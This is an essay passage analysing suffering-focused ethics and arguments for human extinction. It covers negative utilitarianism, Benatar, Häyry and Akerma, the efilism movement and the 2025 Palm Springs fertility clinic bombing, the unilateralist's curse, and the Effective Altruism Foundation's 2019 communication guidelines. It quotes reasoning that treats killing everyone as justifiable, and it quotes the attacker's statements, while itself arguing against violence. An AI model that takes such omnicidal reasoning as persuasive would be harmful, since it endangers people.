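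Someone could instead deny that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones. The natural alternative is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that enough lousy lives would be worse than the ten billion tortured ones. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, but Mogensen suggests that his argument may be a reason to accept it.

The remaining option is to deny that enough lousy lives can always outweigh wonderful ones. One such theory gives each life two scores, one for deep things such as autonomy and meaning and one for more trivial goods and bads. The trivial scores matter only when the deep scores are equal, so a single life with a high deep score can outweigh any number of lousy lives. This would also affect how we judge the world as it is. Mogensen cites an estimate that 10,000 trillion ants are alive. If ants have lousy lives, and such lives add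 up without limit, their suffering could easily outweigh all human happiness. Their suffering could not do so if the best human lives outweigh any number of lousy ones.

The argument is not much of a problem for classical utilitarians, because they are already committed to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. It is much more awkward for people who think agony is worse than any number of minor ills but also want to say that a mostly happy future would be worth having.

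### Benatar and dying out

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, even if the life would contain nothing worse than a pinprick. In his view, pain is bad and pleasure is good for a person who exists. For a person who never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Benatar also argues that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe. The draft paper *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction* (Knutsson 2022) quotes his conclusion that "it would be better if humans (and other species) became extinct".

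Benatar holds that the absence of pleasure is bad only when somebody misses it, but that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to benefit. Critics ask how it can be good if there is nobody for whom it is good. Benatar answers that this asymmetry explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. But the reason may instead be that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit, which concerns how we should act, not which outcomes are better.

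Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. He thinks people who already exist usually have an interest in living on, so even a painless death harms them. He therefore wants humanity to die out by having no more children, and rejects killing as a means. He allows that it might be right to create a dwindling number of new people so that the last generations don't suffer too much. Benatar needs a separate rule against killing less than others do, because he thinks the victims of the painless button lose something that matters to them.

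### Constraints on killing

Mogensen discusses Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Most citizens accept this, but a few leave for good. Mogensen thinks readers who sympathise with those who leave are reacting to the wrong the city does to the child, though they may seem to believe that no amount of joy can make up for such suffering. Leaving does nothing to help the child, so it makes most sense as a refusal to take part in that wrong. Mogensen then imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and the city doesn't depend on its misery, but rescuing it would destroy everything good in Omelas. In this version, he loses the sense that the city's joy can't justify leaving the child to suffer. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that his own reaction to a similar story stays the same after this kind of change.

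People can therefore hold that no happiness makes up for torture and also accept a side constraint against killing. The constraint forbids violent killing and the painless button, since killing a person painlessly still violates their right to live. It does not apply to a peaceful extinction in which nobody forces anyone to be childless.

Adding killing to the list of bad things to reduce isn't enough to rule it out. Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to suffering-focused ethics for the Center for Reducing Suffering mentions theories that aim to reduce other bad things, such as injustice, as well as suffering. Suppose such a theory counts each murder as bad in itself. Killing eight billion people would then be very bad, but a long enough future would contain more murders than that, so the theory could still imply that we should kill everyone now to prevent them. A side constraint avoids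 this problem because it forbids each person to murder, rather than requiring them to minimise the total number of murders.

Many people who accept a constraint against killing think it can be overridden when enough is at stake. Suppose that killing one innocent person is permissible if it spares a million others from torture. At that rate, killing eight billion people would be permissible if it spared 8 × 10¹⁵ people from torture, and a future with 10²⁸ people could contain far more victims than that. Someone who expects suffering on this scale can rule out pressing the painless button only by accepting a constraint that is absolute or nearly so.

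### Character as a reason not to kill

In his essay on virtue, Vinding appeals both to the value of good character and to contractualist considerations about the kind of society we would like to live in. People choosing the rules of their own society would hardly let a stranger kill them all out of pity. A critic might reply that someone convinced that life is mostly suffering could come to see killing as compassionate. Compassion alone may not prevent this, so it matters that Vinding also recommends virtues such as honesty, integrity and cooperativeness.

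Knutsson goes further in *My moral view* and treats questions about what kind of person to be as fundamental to morality. He thinks people should be considerate and honest, and not only because this leads to better outcomes. He imagines people who always act rightly but have sadistic desires and would do severe harm if they had the chance. They still seem morally flawed. A consequentialist could say that a motive is good if it has good effects, but Knutsson replies that dishonesty and ruthlessness would have the best effects in many realistic situations.

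Knutsson considers preventing extreme suffering the top priority, but not one that overrides everything else. He doesn't rank moral principles in a fixed order, and expects people to weigh the considerations in each case. He also rejects the common argument that we can accept a theory that recommends monstrous acts because every theory has some implausible implications. If all the existing theories are that bad, he says, we needn't choose any of them.

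Knutsson counts the lack of implausible implications as an advantage of his view, but admits that it lacks them partly because it has no central principle that could have any. The lack of such a principle protects the view from Smart's kind of refutation, but also means that much depends on the judgement of the person who holds it. Pressing the painless button means deciding for everyone without asking, which is hardly considerate. Someone who gave suffering as much weight as Knutsson does might still judge it the considerate thing to do. Knutsson could tell them that they were badly mistaken, but he has no general rule that would prove it.

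### Risks imposed without consent

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, uses ideas from the ethics of risk that don't depend on any general moral theory. Imposing a risk on someone is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the person hasn't consented, or if somebody else stands to gain, and especially hard if the gain is a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He gives the example of a driver who puts pedestrians in slightly more danger by hurrying. Hurrying seems right if the driver is taking an injured person to hospital to spare them chronic pain, but wrong if the only purpose is to make someone's pleasure more intense.

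Knutsson mostly uses this argument against people who want to fill space with happy beings. Future people can't consent to the risk of extreme suffering, and those who suffer if things go badly won't be the people who would have been happy had things gone well, because such different futures would contain different individuals. Filling space therefore risks terrible harm to some people purely for the benefit of others. Having no children seems much easier to defend. Knutsson thinks it would be a stretch to say that childless adults impose on others all the risks that their children would have reduced, although his argument doesn't rely on this.

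The analysis is less decisive about killing. Someone who killed everyone to prevent suffering would not be doing it for a pure benefit, so the act would lack the feature that makes imposing a risk especially objectionable. But the victims wouldn't have consented, and Knutsson says we should treat involuntary extinction roughly like any other involuntary mass death. He counts the harm as billions of personal disasters, provided that death itself is a disaster for the person who dies. That condition is crucial for the painless button, because its victims feel nothing. *My moral view* lists ruined lives and life projects among the things that are bad in themselves, which suggests that even a painless death could be a disaster.

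### Häyry's two needs and Akerma's criticism

Häyry builds respect for people's choices into negative utilitarianism itself. His theory recognises two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. It then asks a series of questions:

1. Does something frustrate a person's or a group's fundamental needs? If not, nobody has a duty to act.
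2. If they can decide for themselves, do they accept the frustration? If so, nobody has a duty to act.
3. Can they remove it without help? If so, others have no duty to act.
4. If they can't, would helping them frustrate other people's fundamental needs? If not, someone has a duty to help. If so, the theory defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry.

Häyry argues that humanity's continued existence frustrates its members' needs, but that only humanity can decide to die out. He concludes that a unanimous decision to do so would be rational but not a duty. If people prefer to carry on, nobody has a duty to stop them, and he rejects what he calls the Big Red Button. Those who would rather humanity died out may decide only about their own lives. He also opposes killing all other animals, though more tentatively, because their instincts usually seem to aim at survival.

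Valuing autonomy would not be enough for Häyry to reject the button if he only minimised total frustration, because a long future would contain a great many frustrated choices. He refuses to weigh one person's frustration against another's, and describes deferring such conflicts to a wider inquiry as a side constraint. But he also treats humanity as a single agent that accepts its own suffering. The people who want to continue and the people who will suffer for it are often different people, and many of the latter don't exist yet. This looks like a conflict he should defer under his own rules, and he doesn't specify what the inquiry would conclude. His rejection of the button therefore relies more on a right to live than on the procedure.

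Karim Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, thinks the revision is unnecessary. He accuses Häyry of reducing suffering to physical pain, and points out that people and many animals also suffer from losing control over their lives. The accusation is unfair, since Häyry explicitly includes anguish. Their more important disagreement is about violations of autonomy that nobody notices.

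Akerma imagines that he is suffering alone on an island and has written in his diary that he wants to live. Someone kills him instantly out of pity. He thinks this does him no harm, and that it harms nobody else as long as his family and community never find out. He says the same about a device that ends all human life before anyone notices. He concludes that killing one person in a robbery is worse than instantly ending humanity, because the robbery leaves behind people who suffer from it. He calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive" but accepts it, since he regards intuitions as moral commonplaces that may change.

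Akerma adds that he would not press the button, because he would be afraid that it might not work and couldn't overcome his drive for self-preservation. Neither reason is an objection to a device that certainly works. He grants that Häyry's version might cause less anxiety, since people could suffer from knowing that others seriously hold the ordinary version. If a theory counts only felt harms, it provides no objection to the perfect button, because any objection must assume that an act can wrong someone who never notices it.

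| View | Violent killing | Painless button | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Right if nothing else leads to less suffering | Right on the same condition | Right only if no quicker way leads to less suffering |
| Benatar | Wrong | Wrong, because death harms the living | The best way to end humanity |
| Lexical threshold with a side constraint | Wrong | Wrong, unless the constraint gives way | Permitted |
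| Vinding | Wrong | Wrong, as a failure of character and cooperation | Permitted, but wild animals might suffer more |
| Knutsson | Wrong | Wrong, if death is a personal disaster | Permitted |
| Häyry | Wrong | Wrong while people want to live | Rational, but not a duty |
| Akerma | Wrong, because of the suffering it causes | Harms nobody | Desirable, but nobody should force it |

### Movements that want extinction

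Some activists openly campaign for extinction. The best known belong to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026) associates with Les Knight. They want people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover, and they accept no other method. Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, is an online movement to end the reproduction of all sentient beings. Knight reportedly dismissed it as "more human hubris, thinking we know what's best for the natural world".

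The Pro Extinction Movement, which began in 2024, has aims closer to efilism. *Extinctionism*, a text by one of its activists, describes the movement as lawful and opposed to self-harm and violence. The movement wants a strong and healthy humanity to end the suffering of animals first, then of any life elsewhere in the universe, and finally of humans.

Its commitment to non-violence differs from a side constraint. The activist dismisses the objection that extinction would violate people's consent as a "defence mechanism", and argues that anyone who cares about violations of consent should want to end them all through extinction. The activist also accepts causing some suffering to end a larger amount, and attributes disagreement to instincts that prevent opponents from being fully rational. None of this is a plan to hurt anyone, and one activist may not speak for the whole movement. But the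 promise to act lawfully describes how members behave now, and the activist's reasoning gives them no grounds to refuse a button that would cause extinction reliably and painlessly.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which is the absence of humanity afterwards. The process may involve violence, fear and early death, or it may involve only people choosing not to have children.

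Torres uses this distinction to sort views about extinction. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad, so a peaceful and voluntary end would not be bad. On "further-loss" views, the absence of humanity is also bad, perhaps because of the happiness, art or knowledge that will never exist. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct is better than continuing to exist, but most agree that a violent process would be terrible. According to Eulogies for Everyone, Torres accepts an equivalence view, has some sympathy with pro-extinctionism, and thinks voluntary childlessness is the only permissible way to reach extinction.

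Critics can accept all this and still object that, even with a ban on killing, extinction by other means would be welcome. Some writers have welcomed that prospect. Knutsson quotes a comment by Hermann Vetter, published in 1970, that a nuclear war would be a tremendous evil because of the suffering it would cause, but that the instant and painless extinction of humanity would be "the attainment of Nirvana".

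Anyone who accepts constraints faces a milder form of this objection. A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others may still think that one death is better than five. If the patient then dies in an accident, the surgeon can be glad that the five will live without being glad about the accident. But after extinction there are no survivors to be glad for, and the only benefit is that some suffering never happens.

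The philosopher Roger Crisp has asked whether we should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth, though he doesn't claim that extinction would be good. This case is harder because letting the asteroid hit is not killing, so a constraint that forbids only killing doesn't settle it. Benatar and people who hold equivalence views have a reason to deflect it, because the deaths would harm people now alive. On Häyry's theory, those who want to live but can't stop the asteroid themselves have a claim to help, although the suffering of future people could again require the wider inquiry. A person who combines a lexical threshold with only a ban on killing might let the asteroid hit, unless they also accept a duty to rescue people who want to live.

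Knutsson replies in the 2022 draft that "less bad" doesn't mean "good". The views he finds sensible don't involve longing for extinction or being glad about it, but they do give extinction less weight in decisions that also involve other aims. He would rather spend public money on preventing today's violence than on colonising space or preventing asteroid impacts. How bad people think extinction would be might also affect whether they support developing a medical technology that could greatly reduce illness but carries some risk of extinction.

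In the draft, Knutsson considers what people with such views may do, leaving aside killing, forced sterilisation, infiltration and sabotage. He argues that they may publish, advise governments and take part in research, as anyone else may. Someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than survival may even work on asteroid monitoring, as long as they do the job properly. He argues that more dubious methods, such as manipulation and secret deals, are probably permissible for these people if they are permissible for others, but he doesn't claim that they are permissible. *My moral view*, published the following year, is stricter, since it tells everyone not to be manipulative, cunning or ruthless.

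## Whether these beliefs make unilateral violence more likely

Most people who think an empty world would be better also think that nobody may kill to bring it about. Critics worry about the exception, someone who shares the belief but ignores the prohibition on killing. That person would be acting unilaterally, which means acting alone on one's own judgement, against the wishes of others, in a matter that affects everyone. They would not need to persuade anyone or build a movement, so it is little reassurance that hardly anyone agrees with them.

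### Why critics fear a lone attacker

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complains that scholars of extinction risk have studied dangerous technologies but neglected the people who might use them. Torres imagines two worlds. In the first, nearly everybody has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but everybody is peaceful. In the second, only a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon, but everybody is a psychopath. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons. A few months earlier, *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) had made the general point that a technology can destroy the world only if someone uses it, on purpose or by mistake.

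Most terrorists have no reason to want everyone dead, because their own goals require people. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland if humanity no longer existed. A negative utilitarian has no such goal. Torres therefore thinks that negative utilitarians "could emerge as a threat to human survival" once small groups can obtain sufficiently powerful weapons, though they might pose no such danger before then. Torres also lists as possible threats people who believe the world must end to be saved, some radical environmentalists, and people who want to kill as many others as they can.

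A person who sees killing as a rescue may feel guilty about holding back, and the threat of punishment won't deter someone who places no value on their own life. Such a person would also have good reason to keep quiet. Knutsson raised this point about Torres's list of people who had openly expressed a wish to kill everyone. The list omits people who want to kill everyone, or whose morality implies that doing so would be right, but who have never said so.

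In the 2016 essay that names negative utilitarians, Torres gives no example of one who has tried to hurt anybody, and infers the danger from R. N. Smart's argument about what the theory requires. The same method would make many theories look dangerous. Torres concedes in a footnote, which Knutsson welcomed, that classical utilitarianism could arguably create a similar risk. Very few people have advocated killing everyone, and most of them have been environmental extremists, according to Torres's later work as summarised in Eulogies for Everyone.

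### Three beliefs together

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity behind the Foundational Research Institute, tried to say more exactly which beliefs make a person dangerous. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, name three, and call the combination NNT after their initials:

- **Negative future.** On its current course, human civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
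- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** One should always maximise expected value from one's own narrow perspective, disregarding common-sense rules of thumb and even the values of most other people.
- **Taking ideas seriously.** One should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally, and look for creative and unconventional ways to achieve them.

According to the guidelines, holding all three beliefs greatly increases the risk that someone will do harm, though whether they do also depends on what else they believe.

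Violence is less likely when any one of these beliefs is missing. Someone who is pessimistic about the future and takes ideas literally, but respects other people's wishes, might give up a good career to work on suffering risks. Someone who is pessimistic and sees nothing wrong in principle with acting alone, but doesn't take ideas literally, might defend world destruction in a seminar without ever acting on it, as many people do with startling opinions. Someone who takes ideas literally and is ready to act alone, but expects a wonderful future, has no reason to destroy the world.

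That last person could still be dangerous. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies might release powerful AIs against the public's wishes because they expect the AIs to be very happy. If he is right about them, they have everything on the Foundation's list except the pessimism. So the danger seems to come mostly from readiness to act alone, and pessimism mainly determines what the person would try to achieve.

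Concern for suffering is not on the list. It leads to the belief in a negative future only when combined with a pessimistic forecast, and a classical utilitarian with a bleak enough forecast can hold the same belief. Vollmer and colleagues add that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive as far as the empirical facts go. These researchers work on suffering risks because of the weight they give to suffering, or because few others work on those risks.

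The Foundation had no data to support its claim that combining these beliefs makes violence more likely. Its staff were describing a danger they thought they saw in their own circle, and the description is plausible mostly because someone who lacked any one of the beliefs would so clearly have less reason to act violently. The staff already argued against acting alone, and they didn't want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which they regard as a core idea of effective altruism. They therefore focused on the remaining belief, pessimism, and asked people to write about it less.

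### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each person who holds these beliefs is very unlikely to act, the chance that one of them will act grows with their number. Suppose n people could each take some harmful step, and each has an independent chance q of wrongly deciding to take it. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 per cent, this comes to about 10 per cent for 10 people and 63 per cent for 100. Torres uses the same arithmetic for accidents. If 500 people had access to a doomsday button, and each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, somebody would almost certainly press it within ten years.

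*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this can happen to well-meaning people. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting, so he imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and this would have happened however many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

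In their model, an initiative has a true value that nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and each acts if their own estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of making an error greater than 1 and thinking the initiative worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. This happens even though nobody is selfish and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

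Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to require a larger apparent benefit before acting. If the true value is equally likely to be positive or negative, with the same spread as the errors, two people should each act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only when it is above 1. Another way is to let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. Their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", means that a person can defer to the group while still believing it is wrong.

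"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives reasons to doubt its own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though presumably most people with access to them thought a leak would do no good. Much of what we now call progress began with someone who ignored everybody else. Perhaps we just remember the successes better, or perhaps people used to be so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was useful. Neither explanation supports acting alone to cause extinction, because, as the paper notes, a mistaken decision to act alone is worse when nobody can undo it.

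A more serious limit here is that the model assumes everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about whether the initiative would achieve it. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports experiments on unilateral decisions among people, including elected policymakers, who had the same goal but different information. Someone who kills because they think an empty world is best may have made no error by their own standards. Pooling information with the rest of humanity wouldn't change their mind, and averaging their estimate with other people's would mix answers to different questions.

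This person is unwilling to let others have a say. Bostrom and colleagues come close to this point when they ask who should vote. They imagine an initiative that three people could carry out and two of them favour, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They suggest that it may be morally better to count the votes of the millions. Such a vote would reject extinction, but a strict negative utilitarian has no basic reason to accept the result.

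The curse does apply among people who share the negative utilitarian ranking. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an attempt to end humanity would reduce expected suffering only if it had more than a 50 per cent chance of success, and its real chance was tiny. Suppose that 100 people accept the ranking and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of overestimating the odds badly enough to think an attempt is justified. The chance that at least one of them will make that mistake is about 63 per cent. Even if the practical argument against violence is sound, it may deter only the people who apply it correctly.

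That figure overestimates the chance of actual violence, because people who conclude that an act is justified often don't carry it out. If only one in a hundred of them would, the chance that anybody in the group acts falls to about 1 per cent. The formula also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Mistakes should be rarer in a community whose members keep reminding one another why violence backfires, but q could rise for everyone at once in an online forum whose members encourage one another towards violence.

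### The Palm Springs attack

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The clinic stored its embryos elsewhere, so none were harmed. The FBI called the bombing an act of terrorism.

The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, published that June, attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it describes as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. It doesn't mention negative utilitarianism. Prosecutors charged a second man with helping the attacker and alleged that he shared the attacker's views. The second man died in federal custody later that month, according to the Seattle television station KIRO 7, so no court tested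 the allegation.

The attacker left a website and a half-hour recording. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes him as saying "I'm angry that I exist" and complaining that nobody had asked for his consent. He also wrote that a person's death prevents their future suffering and the suffering they would cause others, and that he hoped all life on Earth would end.

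Four labels for beliefs like these are easy to confuse.

| Label | Central claim | Attitude to killing others |
|---|---|---|
| Antinatalism | It is wrong to have children | Most antinatalists reject it |
| Pro-mortalism | It is better to stop existing than to live on | Disputed |
| Efilism | All sentient life should come to an end | Efilists disagree |
| Negative utilitarianism | An act is right if and only if it leads to no more suffering than any alternative | Right only if nothing else leads to less suffering |

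According to Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025), the attacker called himself a pro-mortalist but used that word and "efilism" interchangeably. Pozzoli thinks efilism is the accurate label, because pro-mortalists, as he defines them, oppose harming others. In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, written for Truthdig a month after the attack, Torres says that pro-mortalism can justify murder on one interpretation, and describes efilism as the combination of pro-mortalism and antinatalism.

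Efilism began on YouTube and Reddit around 2007. Eulogies for Everyone credits it to Gary Mosher, who posts videos as Inmendham. He complained that earlier antinatalists had objected only to human births, when the worst suffering occurs in nature. He reportedly liked the name because it sounded a little like "evil", which was how he saw his opponents.

Efilists disagree about violence. Their main Reddit forum, which the platform has since banned, had rules against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects the moderators partly wanted to comply with Reddit's own rules. He also reports that several prominent efilists have excused, downplayed or openly called for violence. Much of the hostility, he says, is aimed at pregnant women and overlaps with misogynist online subcultures. Torres quotes a leading efilist as saying "If you could end suffering tomorrow, probably anything is justifiable". But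 Pozzoli knew of no earlier ideological attack that anyone had linked to efilism.

The day after the bombing, Mosher posted a video denouncing it. Some people are lonely or despondent, he said, and "they have low investment in their existence, and those are dangerous people". He may well be right, but one would expect the founder of a movement to say this after a follower bombed a building. Other antinatalists had expected trouble. The Independent reports that about eight months earlier, in a forum for antinatalists who don't hate parents, someone shared a screenshot of other antinatalists discussing whether to send parents to concentration camps.

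Torres responded by distinguishing the attacker from most antinatalists, who, like Benatar, rely on persuasion. But Torres grouped negative utilitarianism with the attacker's views, calling it a "dangerous idea" that underlies efilism and requires its followers to blow up the world.

### How far the beliefs explain the attack

Torres is partly right to link efilism to negative utilitarianism. Both treat the end of all suffering as an ideal, and the attacker counted the suffering that living people cause to others. But the attacker also complained about consent, which is irrelevant to a theory on which only the amount of suffering matters. The Justice Department's summary, which mentions consent and non-existence, sounds more like a crude version of antinatalism.

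The attack also makes no sense as an attempt to minimise suffering. It injured and frightened people, gave the public a reason to despise anyone with similar concerns, and could have prevented very few births. Tomasik estimates that each American birth prevents billions of short, painful insect lives, and a negative utilitarian who accepted that estimate would want more births.

The attacker seems to have had a different purpose. In his recording he said he wanted "to get people's attention", and he complained at length that social media companies were censoring efilism. Pozzoli argues that he also wanted people to recognise him as a terrorist. The attacker copied the style of earlier attackers' statements, although he shared little of their ideology, and claimed a school shooter as a predecessor. Pozzoli compares the attack with others in China, South Korea and Japan that the press describes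 as revenge on society or as having no reason. If people with very different ideologies, or hardly any, commit similar attacks, this man might have attacked something else had he never heard of efilism.

His personal history points the same way. He wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, and his father told reporters that he had burned down the family home when he was nine. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the FBI described him as acting "with nihilistic ideations". But his history can't be the whole explanation either, since the overwhelming majority of people with that diagnosis never attack anyone. Despondency may also draw people to efilism, in which case the belief and the violence could share a cause.

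Still, the ideology clearly influenced the attack. Pozzoli notes that the attacker chose a fertility clinic because he saw it as a symbol of having children. Without antinatalism he would have had no reason to pick that target, and without an online audience for efilism he might not have expected anyone to understand the choice. It is much easier to show that a belief influenced a violent person's choice of target than that it made the person violent.

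The Palm Springs attacker fits the Foundation's three-part combination only loosely. He thought life was bad on balance and was prepared to override everyone else's wishes. But a person who took the goal of ending suffering literally would have asked whether the bombing would achieve it. The guidelines describe someone who reasons too much and too confidently. The attacker seems to have reasoned badly and been very angry, and warnings about naive consequentialism would probably not have swayed him.

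### What a handful of cases can show

The Foundation stated in 2019 that it was "not aware of specific instances of wrongful aggression". Its staff were well placed to know of such cases in their own small community, but not among strangers who had read their essays online. They also had an interest in reassuring colleagues, although the same document invites people to report anyone planning violence, which suggests they wanted to know.

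A small group's record of no attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. A statistical rule of thumb is that after N person-years without an event, the yearly rate per person could still be as high as 3/N. If the community had 200 members for the six years up to 2019, that would be 1,200 person-years, so the record alone could not rule out a rate of one attack a year for every 400 members. Hardly anyone would believe a rate that high, but their doubt would rest less on the record than on what we know about people in general and these people in particular.

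Efilists have carried out one attack, and nobody knows how many efilists there are. Torres guesses "perhaps a few hundred". If there were 300 of them from 2007 to 2025, the rate was one attack per 5,400 person-years, which would be alarming. If 30,000 people held the view quietly, it was one per 540,000. Even with an exact count of believers, one attack would not be enough to estimate the underlying rate precisely, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of attacks over that period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

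There is also a selection effect, because people started counting efilists after one of them had attacked somebody. Suppose each of 100 obscure online movements has a 1 per cent chance of producing an attacker in a given decade. By the same formula used for the unilateralist's curse, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will, and whichever movement does will then look uniquely dangerous.

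Surveys could help estimate the number of believers, but only if they measured how many people hold all the relevant beliefs at once. Nearly half the people in Vinding's informal survey refused to accept even brief intense suffering in exchange for extra happiness, so if putting suffering first were enough to make people dangerous, we would have noticed. Asking separately about each of the Foundation's three beliefs wouldn't be much better. If a tenth of a community held each belief, the share holding all three would be one in a thousand if the beliefs were unrelated, and one in ten if the same people held them all. Three separate surveys would give identical results in both cases, although the second community would contain a hundred times as many people to worry about.

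Defenders of suffering-focused views often reply that every ideology has violent adherents. Nationalists, religious believers and environmentalists have all killed for their causes, and we don't usually conclude that their ideas are false or that the peaceful majority can't be trusted. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the Palm Springs attacker as typical, but a weaker one to someone who asks whether these beliefs raise the risk of violence at all, because ideologies surely differ in how often their followers turn violent. With one attack and no reliable count of believers, nobody can say how efilism compares. The sources that blame negative utilitarianism for efilism base this on its logic and don't count crimes by negative utilitarians themselves.

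The critic's best remaining point is that a successful negative utilitarian would do far more damage than a successful nationalist, who wants some people to survive. This holds even if negative utilitarians are much less likely to be violent. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates four aims a destructive person might have: killing a large part of humanity, ending civilisation, starting a worldwide war, and causing extinction. Only extinction would serve a strict negative utilitarian. Almost any real attempt would fall short of it and add to suffering, so nearly everything a lone attacker could do would be wrong under the theory.

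This is less reassuring if someone misjudges the odds or if the odds change. For now, few people have the means to do harm on that scale. *Who shapes global risk*, a discussion of the same literature, observes that usually only a very few groups, and not one's neighbours, can influence something like a nuclear war. Torres similarly argues in the Truthdig article that people in Silicon Valley who would welcome humanity's replacement by AI are a far greater threat than lone attackers, because they have the power to shape the future. Like the 2016 warning about negative utilitarians, that judgement rests mostly on what people have said would be good, which is uncertain evidence of what they would do.

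## The 2019 communication guidelines and the dispute over them

When the Effective Altruism Foundation asked people to write less about a bleak future, it hoped for more cooperation and more attention to its research in return. By the Foundation's account, people worried about suffering risks and people worried about extinction had hardly worked together before 2018, so its research got less attention than it might have. By July 2019 each group had its own guidelines for writing about the long-term future, neither of them public. The Foundation's staff had written one set, and an employee of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had written the other. That same month, Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation a $1 million grant.

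### What the Foundation asked of its own side

The Foundation's guidelines date from March 2019, and their last revision from 10 September. They apply to all public communication, from personal blogs and meetups to scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Make it less likely that readers will contemplate causing extinction.
2. Discuss suffering-focused views in a balanced way.
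3. Promote cooperation and compromise.
4. Put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and use them only where the point requires them.

Under the first, writers should ask whether anyone could conclude from their text that extinction would be a good idea, even someone who had only heard a garbled version of it. Vollmer and colleagues consider a text especially risky if it praises efforts to raise extinction risk, draws attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggests methods. They say an author whose text is mainly about such ideas should reconsider publishing it. In general, they advise writing about practical ways to reduce suffering risks rather than about how the future could be bad overall, since plenty of articles on the theory already exist. Researchers can still share theoretical work privately.

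Balance means going "beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against one's own position and, where appropriate, saying how widely effective altruists accept them. The suggested reading includes works on moral uncertainty by Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, and the doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, the Open Philanthropy employee who wrote the other guidelines. On near-term suffering, the guidelines suggest appealing to the fact that everyone thinks suffering is bad rather than to a suffering-focused theory.

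A checklist gives steps for following this advice. Before starting, writers should consider whether a more practical topic would do most of the same good, whether the benefits of a new text outweigh its risks, and whether to write it with an opponent. Before publishing, they should imagine their least sophisticated reader, check that they have treated other views charitably, and ask for comments from people who disagree. Vollmer and his co-author Lukas Gloor also offered to read drafts. Hardly any frank discussion of the world-destruction argument could pass the test of the least sophisticated reader, because a careless enough reader can mistake an objection for a recommendation.

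The guidelines are stricter on violence. Vollmer and colleagues doubt that violence could ever be part of the best plan for reducing suffering, but they declare it unacceptable whether or not they are right about that. They ban acts that are violent, severe and plainly wrong by common-sense standards. In Beckstead's test cases, robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause breaks the rule, but stealing a laptop for the same cause doesn't, because it isn't violent, and neither does lying to a charity's donors. The ban also doesn't cover an animal activist who badly injures an attacking guard during a break-in, because self-defence makes the case unclear. The guidelines still condemn many acts outside the ban. People who commit or advocate banned violence are unwelcome in the community. The Foundation also wanted to hear early about anyone seriously considering such violence, though considering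 it would not by itself be grounds for exclusion.

### What Beckstead asked of the other side

Vollmer and colleagues say that Beckstead wrote his guidelines in response to theirs. Beckstead's (2019) *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* is mainly for effective altruist organisations that write about the long-term future and existential risks, which include extinction and other permanent disasters for humanity.

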